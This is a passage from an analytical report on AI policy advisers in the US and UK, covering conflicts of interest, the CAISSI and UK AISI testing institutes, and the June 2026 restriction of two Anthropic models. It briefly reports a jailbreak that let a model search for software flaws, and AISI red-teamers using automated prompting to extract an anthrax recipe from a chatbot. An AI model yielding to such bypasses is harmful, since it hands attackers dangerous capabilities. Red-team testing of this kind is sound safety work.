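Defenders of the fellowships say they fill a shortage of expertise in government. Zwetsloot said that government offices need their own permanent experts, partly to keep corporate lobbyists from overpowering them, and that he hoped Horizon would one day be unnecessary. Even Cruz has said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. An office that gave up its fellow would probably hear more from companies. Transformer reports that Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying last year and Google $16.5 million, though not all of it concerned AI.

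This argument establishes a need for experts but doesn't show that Horizon's experts give good advice. Founders Pledge, which recommends charities to donors, interviewed fellows and others in Washington and reported that every fellow had found a post. It said it was too early to judge the effect on careers. Neither job placements nor career effects would show whether fellows had given senators accurate information.

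### What has changed by 2026

Horizon is now larger and reaches more senior officials. In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000. For the group starting in 2027, Binghamton University lists salaries of $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for a new senior category, whose members will lead teams and advise senior decision-makers. A separate rapid-response programme places experienced people in executive agencies as soon as possible. Horizon says that more than 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, and that host organisations direct all of the fellows' work.

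Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of TechCongress graduates have gone into public service or non-profits. That figure and Horizon's cover different kinds of job, so they don't show that Horizon's fellows are more committed to government. They do suggest that both programmes produce brokers who stay in that role after their fellowships end, which makes the choice of fellows more important.

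The political climate has become much less friendly. In November 2025 David Sacks, the investor advising Trump on AI, argued in a post that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He cited research that traced money for AI-risk groups to a few effective altruist donors, including Moskovitz (Fortune, 2025). According to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), by September 2026 the Department of War, the administration's name for the defence department, was tweeting "Americanism, not effective altruism". A senior Pentagon official called the movement's ideology "dangerous".

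Horizon's current notice, which Rutgers University published, still lists the Department of War and the White House among the places where it has put fellows. A fellow there now has a reason to play down any link with effective altruism, and perhaps any worry about AI that sounds connected to it. An official who learns of the link may dismiss a correct warning because of who paid for the fellow's training. According to Pirate Wires, most of Biden's senior AI staff have gone to universities and think tanks, and some to AI companies.

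### Looking for influence in the documents

The released documents on Buchanan show who employed him and who paid, and later interviews are unlikely to change that. The documents do not show what he said in meetings, or whether the White House would have restricted chip exports without him. Congress is even harder to examine, because the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to it.

Reporters therefore have to ask the offices what fellows worked on, and the offices have reasons to be discreet. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not tell Politico whether the Horizon fellow was working on the licensing plan, and said that the senator made his own decisions. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said much the same and added that senior staff supervised its fellow. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of foreign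 ones. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped, which leaves open how much the fellow contributed, if anything.

Alstott's licensing proposal offers a better chance of tracing advice into policy because it has a date and a known group of recipients. A researcher with the text could compare it with the framework that Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published later in 2023. Shared wording would show that the proposal had reached the people writing the framework, but not that they got the idea from Alstott, since Altman had already publicly urged Congress to adopt licensing.

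## Case reports: investors and laboratory researchers in the second Trump administration

Open Philanthropy's money reached Washington mainly through universities, think tanks and fellowships. The second Trump administration has drawn more of its AI advisers from venture capital and AI companies. These advisers' potential gains are often easier to identify, because shares have a price, but it is still hard to show that an interest changed anyone's advice.

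### David Sacks's investments and waivers

In December 2024 Trump chose the venture capitalist David Sacks to advise him on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks took the job as a special government employee, a status for people who are appointed for a limited number of days and can keep outside work under looser ethics rules. He remained a general partner at his firm, Craft Ventures, and a host of the podcast *All-In*.

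A special government employee may serve for 130 days in any 365, or about half of all working days. In September 2025 eight members of Congress wrote to Sacks because they suspected he had exceeded that limit. According to *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, he would have reached it on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. The lawmakers didn't know how many days he had actually worked, so their letter didn't establish a breach.

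David Sacks's investments drew more attention. The New York Times investigated his AI and cryptocurrency holdings in late 2025. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report, says public documents showed that Sacks and Craft Ventures still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI after he sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. That count doesn't show what the investments were worth, and "ties to AI" could describe almost any software start-up by then. Still, there were so many holdings that most decisions on AI policy would have affected some of them.

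The White House responded by giving him ethics waivers, which allow an official to work on matters that his investments would normally bar him from. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis, and she found their breadth highly unusual. She also called them "carte blanche" to influence AI policy in ways that might greatly affect his own finances (Allyn, *Trump's AI adviser faces questions over use of position*).

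Sacks replied on his podcast that he had divested hundreds of millions of dollars in technology investments, at a substantial cost to his net worth. He said the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and concluded that he had no conflicts. He accused the Times of distorting or ignoring the facts, and the newspaper stood by its reporting.

The cost may well be real, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks he took the job for the money. It says less about his incentives once he was in office, because those depended on what he had kept. Suppose an adviser sells $200 million of shares for $150 million and keeps another $100 million. He has lost $50 million, and a policy that raises the value of his remaining shares by a tenth would still earn him $10 million. (These figures are invented.)

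The ethics office's approval is a stronger defence, since its staff could see more of his finances than his critics. But a waiver does not remove his financial interest. Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury had also introduced a bill that would have required the office to agree before the White House issued such waivers, which suggests that the White House could have issued them without that agreement.

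Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NPR that he was less worried about Sacks's conflicts than about his judgement. In Bannon's view, Sacks cared only about the technology industry's dominance and had no regard for public safety. If Bannon is right, making Sacks sell all his investments would have changed little. A venture capitalist who thinks regulation holds back technology will tend to buy technology shares, so his beliefs and his holdings both give him reason to oppose regulation, and it is hard to tell which of them shapes his advice.

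In December 2025 Trump signed an order, which Sacks had helped shape, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered onerous. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the order for months. Sacks argued that the country needed a single national framework, and many companies in his portfolio would presumably have welcomed one. Sacks had proposed the idea several times before without success, so Trump did not automatically adopt his suggestions.

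### The call before the June order

Sacks left his post in March 2026 to become co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. Two months later, he had perhaps his clearest effect on policy when he persuaded Trump, in a last-minute call, not to sign a planned order that would have given the government time to examine powerful AI models before their release. This account comes from *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report, published in the Hindustan Times, which relies mostly on unnamed sources. A White House team had spent months negotiating the order, and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, were surprised and unhappy.

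The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House* reports that Sacks's reason was a fear that a voluntary system would become mandatory, with companies needing the government's permission to release a model. In June, Trump signed a compromise that gave the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in the earlier plan.

The 60-day difference affects both companies and testers. If a company releases a new model every four months, a 90-day review takes up about three-quarters of the time between releases, while a 30-day review takes up a quarter. The shorter review also gives testers a third of the time to find problems.

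This is better evidence of influence than most, because Trump was ready to sign, took a call and then did not sign. It's harder to say how much of the final compromise was due to Sacks. Musk also spoke to Trump about the order by telephone. The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, often urged Trump to regulate lightly, though he may have needed little persuading.

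The Spokesman-Review also notes that people who have left the government do not face the same ethical constraints as those inside it. The waivers and the 130-day limit applied to Sacks's government job, but he made the call after he had left it, as someone Trump knew and listened to. The Senate staff members who became lobbyists lost much of their revenue when their senator retired, whereas Trump was still in office after Sacks left.

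Some officials privately researched Sacks's businesses to see whether he could profit from blocking regulation. The Journal does not report what they found. By then he had made public disclosures, received waivers and sold part of his portfolio, but colleagues who had to deal with his advice still could not tell whether he stood to gain.

### Sriram Krishnan's role and departure

Sriram Krishnan was Sacks's closest ally in the White House. In December 2024 Trump named him senior policy adviser for AI, to coordinate AI policy across the government, according to FedScoop's *Trump taps Michael Kratsios, Lynne Parker for tech and science roles*. He had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz and had worked at Facebook and Twitter.

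Krishnan helped design the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which set out how to reduce regulation and build more data centres. He also helped write the order against state AI laws. His former firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had wanted the order, but that doesn't establish that he was doing the firm a favour. People at the firm and in Trump's White House had similar views on regulation, which is probably one reason he moved easily from one to the other.

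Trump told guests at a holiday party that without Krishnan things "certainly on AI, would not function well". In June 2026, the Spokesman-Review reported that Krishnan would leave at the end of the month to set up an outside institution to influence technology policy. It attributed the plan to one unnamed person, though a White House spokesman said the administration looked forward to working with him in his "new venture". If the plan goes ahead, Krishnan, like Sacks, will have given up a government post while continuing to advise the people he worked for.

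### Dean Ball's move to OpenAI

Dean Ball joined the White House's science and technology office as a policy adviser in April 2025 and left four months later, after the release of the AI Action Plan. FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan* quotes him as saying that nobody had pushed him out and that he was not the best person to carry out the plan. In a later podcast published by Lawfare, he described his knowledge of the federal government as "intermediate fluency", which he thought was not good enough for that job.

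Ball returned to a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, and in June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI. Ball (2026) wrote in *That Untravell'd World* that he would start on 6 July and lead a new team working on catastrophic risk, self-improving AI, the labour market and the company's relations with governments. He kept a post at the think tank. He said that, with some exceptions, nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit his newsletter, and that he would not have taken the job without this independence.

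OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Axios that he was glad to have Ball and expected to disagree with him at times (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank, called Ball's move good news for American leadership in AI (*Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, 2026).

The administration received Ball differently. On the weekend of 18 and 19 July, just after the release of a powerful Chinese model that anyone can download, he wrote that the government would eventually decide its best strategy was to create regulatory risk for American companies that use Chinese AI. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called Ball the "supreme village idiot" of AI, and that Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture,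 since OpenAI would benefit. Ball replied that he was not proposing the strategy as a good idea.

Ball's remark changed as others passed it on. Axios presents it as a prediction, while The Western Journal's *Pentagon Official Calls Ex-White House AI Architect 'Village Idiot'* says Ball suggested that the administration *should* discourage the use of Chinese models. SmarterX, which produces a podcast on AI in business, also uses "should". A reader of the later versions would think Ball was asking the government to help his employer. (Sacks allowed for both readings and said that using regulatory uncertainty as a competitive weapon would be unacceptable either way.)

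Ball's employer sells access to closed models, so it would gain if companies avoided free Chinese ones. Sacks's firm has stakes in many AI start-ups, some of which may save money by building on free models. Both men therefore had a possible financial reason for their positions, though they could also have believed them sincerely.

Later in the summer, according to SmarterX's account of a New York Post article, White House officials warned OpenAI that hiring Ball could damage its relations with the administration. Three unnamed officials said he had exaggerated his role in the Action Plan, and described him as a fairly junior analyst whose colleagues regularly ignored his ideas. Ball says he was the plan's main drafter. Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*, a hostile profile, also calls him the primary author, though the group may have taken this from Ball himself. Both accounts could be largely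 true, because the person who drafts a plan may not decide what goes into it.

The profile lists other facts that could make the move look suspicious: OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, and Ball has repeatedly supported one of its main aims, a federal law to override state AI laws. But he held these views before OpenAI hired him. He opposed a California safety bill in 2024, as OpenAI did. In February 2026 he also attacked the Pentagon for labelling Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, a risk to its supply chain. This record suggests that OpenAI hired someone it mostly agreed with rather than bought his opinions. His writing after joining will be harder to interpret, because readers won't know what he has decided to leave out.

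Ball and Sacks also agreed more than their quarrel suggests. In May, Sacks warned that the planned order could become a mandatory approval system. In June, after Trump had signed the shorter version, Ball wrote that it was in effect such a system. In the same essay, he complained that nobody he knew in the administration had experience of frontier AI, and mentioned an expert whom senior officials had fired within days. Paul Roetzer, the founder of SmarterX, suspects that this passage angered officials most.

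That same month, Ball said on a podcast that about 15 people were improvising the government's AI policy, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026). His figure is close to what reporters found, though it sounds rhetorical and he was about to join a company those people regulate. Two accounts of who shaped the decisions that spring and summer, in Axios and Transformer, name 13 officials and advisers between them, including Sacks and Krishnan, and hardly any of the 13 had a technical background in AI.

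### CAISSI loses its directors

The administration did have people who understood frontier AI, most of them in a small office at the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created the office in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by autumn 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests frontier AI models, mostly under voluntary agreements with the companies that make them.

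Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended. His appointment in 2024 drew objections over his views about the danger of advanced AI. He nevertheless kept the job under an administration that had little patience with such views. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the summer of 2026, says that many people consider the centre's technical staff among the best in Washington. (Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, is Coefficient Giving, the former Open Philanthropy.)

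In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct the centre, but he was out after four days. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, officials asked him to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. But a Commerce Department official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to move in a different direction, and thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. In this account, he was still going through the paperwork for new staff when the department selected Chris Fall, a science official from the first Trump administration.

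The accounts disagree about whether Burns had started the job, but not necessarily about why he lost it, because the department gave no reason for changing direction. The Post's explanation fits the circumstances, since Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without restrictions, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared the company a national security risk. Strangely, nobody in the White House noticed Burns's most recent employer until after his selection. Perhaps the Commerce Department chose him for his expertise and officials elsewhere saw only the company's name.

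Fall resigned in July, three months after he started. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, the director of the centre's parent agency, took over in the meantime. In November the centre still had no permanent director, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

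The public also lost access to information about the centre's work. In May the Commerce Department removed from its website, without explanation, a section on the centre's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for such tests in August but did not publish it.

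There may be good reasons to keep some results private, since a report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards could help an attacker. But a centre could publish how many tests it ran and how serious the problems were without describing the method. Outsiders could then compare this with what the companies and officials claimed.

Money is another difficulty for the centre, whose regular budget is $10 million a year. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, told a House committee in July that the centre could use more, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted to recruit expert testers for short terms, which would add to the number of brokers who soon leave. The committee unanimously passed a bill to give the centre a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican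 Jay Obernolte, thinks the figure should eventually be nearer $100 million.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA took this from The Information, which cited a White House official. The official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made. In November two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office.

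Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the change thought working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen. Because the centre no longer publishes its reports, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether anyone had altered one.

### How two Anthropic models went offline

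The centre's weak position mattered on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic had limited access to Mythos 5 because the model was good at finding security flaws in software. Earlier that week it had released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against this use. The government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic then shut off access for everyone, probably because it could not readily tell which users were foreign.

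According to Anthropic, the government believed that someone had found a *jailbreak* (a way around a model's safeguards) that let Fable search for software flaws. Amazon seems to have warned officials. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, citing one unnamed person, reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns with senior officials that week. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Jassy told Bessent about a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found.

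Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* and Transformer help show who else was involved. The table lists each person's role and how strong the evidence is.

| Person | Reported part | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Jassy, Amazon | Raised security concerns with officials | One unnamed source, in Reuters |
| Scott Bessent, treasury secretary | Was Amazon's point of contact, and later pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access | Axios and Transformer, without named sources |
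| Chris Fall, then CAISSI's director | Received a technical briefing; his staff seem to have tested the model days before the shutdown | Transformer, which is cautious about both |
| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Signed the letter imposing the controls | Axios |
| Susie Wiles, chief of staff | Pressed for access to reopen, with Bessent | Transformer |
| David Sacks, outside adviser | Defended the decision the next day | His own public post |

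Amazon did not confirm that it had spoken to the government about Anthropic. It said that governments often ask large cloud providers about possible security risks and that it does not share details of those conversations, according to Insider.gr's *Amazon*, a Greek version of a longer Reuters report.

Amazon had several interests in the matter. It is one of Anthropic's biggest investors and rents the company computing power. A shutdown was bad for both businesses, particularly as Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. These interests make the warning more believable, since people are seldom suspected of exaggerating the faults of something they own. But Amazon also develops its own AI models, and its cloud customers would be among the victims if attackers used Fable to find flaws in their software. An official who knew about only one of Amazon's roles could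 misjudge the warning, trusting it too much if they knew only about the investment or too little if they knew only that Amazon was a competitor.

Judging by the reports, the government almost certainly believed there was a jailbreak, but accounts differ on how much it mattered. Anthropic said the method uncovered only minor flaws, which other publicly available models could also find. Sacks wrote that officials had acted reluctantly, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Both accounts could be true, since Amodei might have refused because he thought the flaws were minor.

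Someone could have tested this by using the jailbreak to have Fable search a set of programs for flaws, then giving the same programs to the best models already on the market. If Fable found a hundred serious flaws and the other models found 98 of them, the jailbreak would add little to the danger, but if they found only 40, Amazon's alarm would look justified. RAND made a similar comparison in its study of biological attacks.

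CAISI may have done something like this. Its results are not public, so nobody outside the government can say whether they supported Amazon, Anthropic or neither. Transformer concludes that the centre's tests had little influence on the decision, which it attributes to a struggle between people the president listened to. According to the article, Britain's AI Security Institute had already found several vulnerabilities in the two models, so finding another was not extraordinary in itself.

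The order was also an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because it barred foreigners from using the models although an American could use the same method to attack the same software. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy expert at the University of California, told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out", because it even stopped Anthropic's British and Canadian employees from doing research. The jailbreak also doesn't explain the action against Mythos well, since the safeguard in question belonged to Fable. Export controls may have been the quickest legal power Lutnick had.

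If the Journal's account is right, the technical claim went from Amazon's researchers to Jassy, from Jassy to Bessent, and from Bessent to the officials who wrote the order. Neither Bessent nor Lutnick is a computer scientist. A detail such as "these flaws are minor" or "other models find them too" could easily have been lost at any of these steps, as details about triclosan were in the retelling experiment. Fall's staff could have checked the original evidence, and perhaps did, but nobody had to listen to them.

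Technical staff played a larger part in what followed. Fall held meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the next Monday, while Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company. Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser who shares Sacks's outlook, pushed for terms that were friendlier to industry. Neither Transformer nor Axios gives the terms on which access returned. This omission is important because the terms would help show what the dispute was about. If Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards, the government's concerns were probably justified. The officials may instead have accepted Anthropic's view that the flaws were minor, if it got the models back without changing anything.

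Sacks's defence of the controls on Anthropic is hard to reconcile with his advice the month before, when he opposed the executive order because companies might end up needing permission to release their models. According to Axios, the controls effectively created a licensing regime, which could eventually apply to other companies. Sacks may have thought a known security flaw justified an exception. He also had a long history of conflict with Anthropic.

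### Trust that depends on political allegiance

In May 2025 Sacks called the people warning about AI, among whom he counted Anthropic, "committed leftists" and "Trump haters", according to *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology*, a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. He had some grounds for the second phrase in Amodei's case, since before the 2024 election Amodei had compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" and urged friends to vote for Kamala Harris. Sacks later accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would suit it. By December 2025 Amodei was in Washington trying to repair the relationship, according to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025).

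A president has some reason to prefer advisers who share his politics, because in models of cheap talk an official can believe more of what an adviser says when their aims are closer. But political allegiance is only a rough guide to whether two people have the same aims on a question about AI. When Trump appointed Krishnan, the activist Laura Loomer attacked him for his views on immigration, which had nothing to do with AI. Ball shared the administration's dislike of licensing and state AI laws, yet its officials later wanted to discredit him.

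Allegiance is an even worse guide to accuracy. Anthropic had a commercial interest in some kinds of regulation, and its chief executive disliked the president, but neither fact made it wrong about what its models could do. In the spring of 2026, an unnamed senior official described Mythos as a "red flashing light", and the White House held calls about it around the clock for days. By then, officials had seen the model for themselves. They might have prepared sooner if they had taken the company's earlier warnings more seriously.

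The harm extends to other experts. AI researchers can see from Burns's case that a job at the wrong company may end a government career within a week. Those who join the government anyway have a reason to avoid saying anything that sounds like Anthropic's position, even when the evidence supports it. Christiano kept his post, which shows that the pressure does not force everyone out, but a head of AI safety attracts less political attention than a director.

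Loyalty does not always make up for a lack of expertise either. Cairncross was a longtime official of the Republican National Committee, and senators had questioned his lack of cybersecurity experience before confirming him. In November 2026 the administration replaced him with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, another Journal report, cites an unnamed person who said Trump supported the dismissal because Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. By then, a series of failures at banks, airlines and federal agencies had made the consequences of inexperience much easier to see.

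People with direct access to Trump can also bypass his official advisers. Demis Hassabis, the chief scientist of Google's parent company, spent part of the summer of 2026 pitching an industry-funded body to set safety standards, and many executives liked the idea. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk separately told Trump they disliked it, partly because they feared it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The officials who had worked on the plan were not in those conversations. Trump decided against it. The three men may have been right about the concentration of power, but their own companies compete with or sell to the companies they named.

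Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. An adviser whose standing depends on loyalty to Trump will have little to offer a Democratic committee chair, even if he understands AI well. If CAISSI's staff are working for the White House by then, the chair may also distrust their test results, and without published reports she would have little to check them against.

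## Case reports: institutes and expert panels in place of single advisers

Britain's early AI advisers, like the second Trump administration's, were investors with stakes in AI companies, but the government then built an institute with its own technical staff. An institute should depend less on any one person, because its files and contacts remain when somebody leaves. Officials can also question the people who ran a test. International panels go further by combining the judgement of experts from many countries.

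### Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford

In June 2023 Ian Hogarth became chair of the British government's AI Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became UK AISI. He had studied AI at Cambridge and co-founded the venture capital firm Plural Platform. According to The Independent's *Tech investor Ian Hogarth to chair Government’s AI taskforce*, he would report directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary.

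Hogarth owned shares in four companies whose work fell directly within the taskforce's scope. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), a register from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, records that he sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged not to profit personally from his shares in Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, another AI company, though the department considered it out of scope.

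Hogarth sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair. If a holding was worth £1 million then and £3 million when he sold it, he would have received £1 million, so he could not profit from anything he did in office that raised the price. This goes further than the waivers for David Sacks, who kept many of his investments. But Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural. He agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope and not to share confidential information, though outsiders had to trust him to keep the two jobs apart.

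Matt Clifford, a co-founder of the investment firm Entrepreneur First, represented Sunak at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. He then led the review behind the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, and in January 2025 he became AI adviser to the new prime minister, Keir Starmer. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) lists about 40 companies in which he had invested directly.

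The department let him keep most of these investments, though he had to try to sell his shares in Faculty. He could not make new investments in AI or change the size of his holdings without permission. He had to stay out of procurement decisions and leave any discussion of a matter in which he had a financial interest. He probably could not have followed that last condition strictly and still done the job, since almost any policy that spread the use of AI could have helped some of the companies.

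The public register named Entrepreneur First but not the companies it had invested in. Democracy for Sale obtained a fuller list under freedom of information law and reported in *Revealed* that the firm held stakes in 449 technology companies. George Havenhand of Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, said that withholding the interests raised "serious questions" about whether the department was managing potential conflicts of interest robustly.

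The register also omitted Clifford's role at an AI investment fund belonging to the advisory firm Hakluyt. Democracy for Sale blamed Clifford in its headline, *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*, but the department said he had "declared all relevant outside interests with the department in full". If so, the department left the role out of the register. Its senior civil servant could still decide when Clifford should leave the room, but journalists and rival companies couldn't check those decisions without the full list.

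Clifford and Hogarth also had business ties to each other. Hogarth chaired Phasecraft, a quantum computing company in which Clifford owned shares, and Clifford had invested in Plural. A minister who consulted both would have heard from two people in the same part of the investment world.

Clifford left the adviser's job in July 2025 for personal reasons, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). A year later he joined Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America (The Stack, *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*), and he planned to stay on as chair of ARIA. ARIA licenses Anthropic's technology (The Next Web, *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*). The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the two roles a "clear conflict of interest", while Anthropic said he would recuse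 himself from matters involving the company (MLex, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

On 7 September 2026 Clifford announced that he would step down from ARIA so that his new job would not become "a distraction" from its work. At the government's request, he agreed to stay until 6 November, with safeguards (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). None of this is evidence that he favoured Anthropic while he was an adviser. A UK Parliament letter written after he resigned, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, was mostly about the officials, including whether the government's procedures were good enough to catch such conflicts before anyone approved an appointment.

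### UK AISI and its American counterpart

UK AISI has about 100 employees from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express, describes four of them asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until the chatbot gave them a recipe. The institute shares such results with the company that makes the chatbot, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

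A minister with such an institute can ask the people who tried to break a safeguard whether it works, and see the transcript of their attempt, instead of taking a single adviser's word for it.

The institute can't compel companies to do anything. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether it would gain binding regulatory functions, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). CAISSI, which was still called CAISI in the summer of 2026, has no such powers either, but the two bodies differ in most other ways.

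| | UK AISI | CAISSI (formerly CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Funding in 2026 | Nearly $90 million | About $15 million |
| Staff | About 100 | Less than a third as many |
| Publication | Released findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced it | Has had to withhold its model assessments since June |
| Standing in government | Chief technology officer also advised the prime minister until September 2026 | Little apparent influence on the decision to restrict Mythos and Fable |

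Press reports differ widely on the funding gap between the British and American institutes. The New York Times compared £360 million (about $480 million) for the British institute with about $10 million "this year" for the American one, a ratio of 48 to one. Transformer put the ratio at almost six to one, counting the American centre's regular $10 million and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. That implies nearly $90 million a year for UK AISI. At that rate £360 million would last more than five years, so it is almost certainly a total for several years. Six to one is therefore the fairer comparison, or about nine to one without the loan.

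The gap may soon widen. The British government promised the institute another £120 million in its October 2026 budget, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. The report does not specify the period this money covers either.

UK AISI's larger budget seems to have produced more published results. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre. The companies chose what to include, and the centre may have reported its findings privately, so the documents don't reliably show which staff is more able. But officials outside the US government can learn only from what the centre is free to publish.

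### Jade Leung's two jobs

Jade Leung was chief technology officer of UK AISI when she replaced Clifford as the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. She had helped found GovAI, an AI governance research centre, and had led governance work at OpenAI (GovAI's *Jade Leung*). She split her time between the institute and Downing Street, and as adviser she reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary (the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*).

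Under this arrangement, if one of the institute's tests went badly, the prime minister could hear about it directly from someone who knew how her colleagues had run it. In Washington, by contrast, the warning about Fable seems to have gone from Amazon's researchers to their chief executive and then to the treasury secretary.

But the arrangement also removed a check on the institute. An outside adviser might have asked whether its testers had exaggerated a finding or missed something, whereas Leung would have been questioning her own team. A prime minister who heard the same conclusion from the institute and his adviser might also have mistaken it for two independent opinions.

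Leung's responsibilities as adviser included both economic growth and safety. When she left the post, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised her for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones across the country. One person who understands both subjects may be very good at balancing them, but the prime minister would then hear her conclusion and might not hear the argument that two separate advisers would have had in front of him.

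At the end of September 2026 Jade Leung gave up both her full-time jobs because of personal circumstances, which left the prime minister without an AI adviser and the institute without a chief technology officer. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would stay on as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new team at the centre of government, and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

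The institute still got its message to the prime minister, by then Andy Burnham, two months later. Its directors' letter warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham quoted the letter's conclusion, including the words "though remain highly uncertain", to a parliamentary committee on 30 November (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

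The institute gave the caveat to the prime minister, who passed it on to Parliament. 10 Downing Street's press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says that AI "could" soon improve itself but leaves out how uncertain the institute was. Burnham had asked the institute to publish its letter, so anyone could compare it with the press release, whereas nobody outside Churchill's government could have made such a comparison with Lindemann's minute in 1942.

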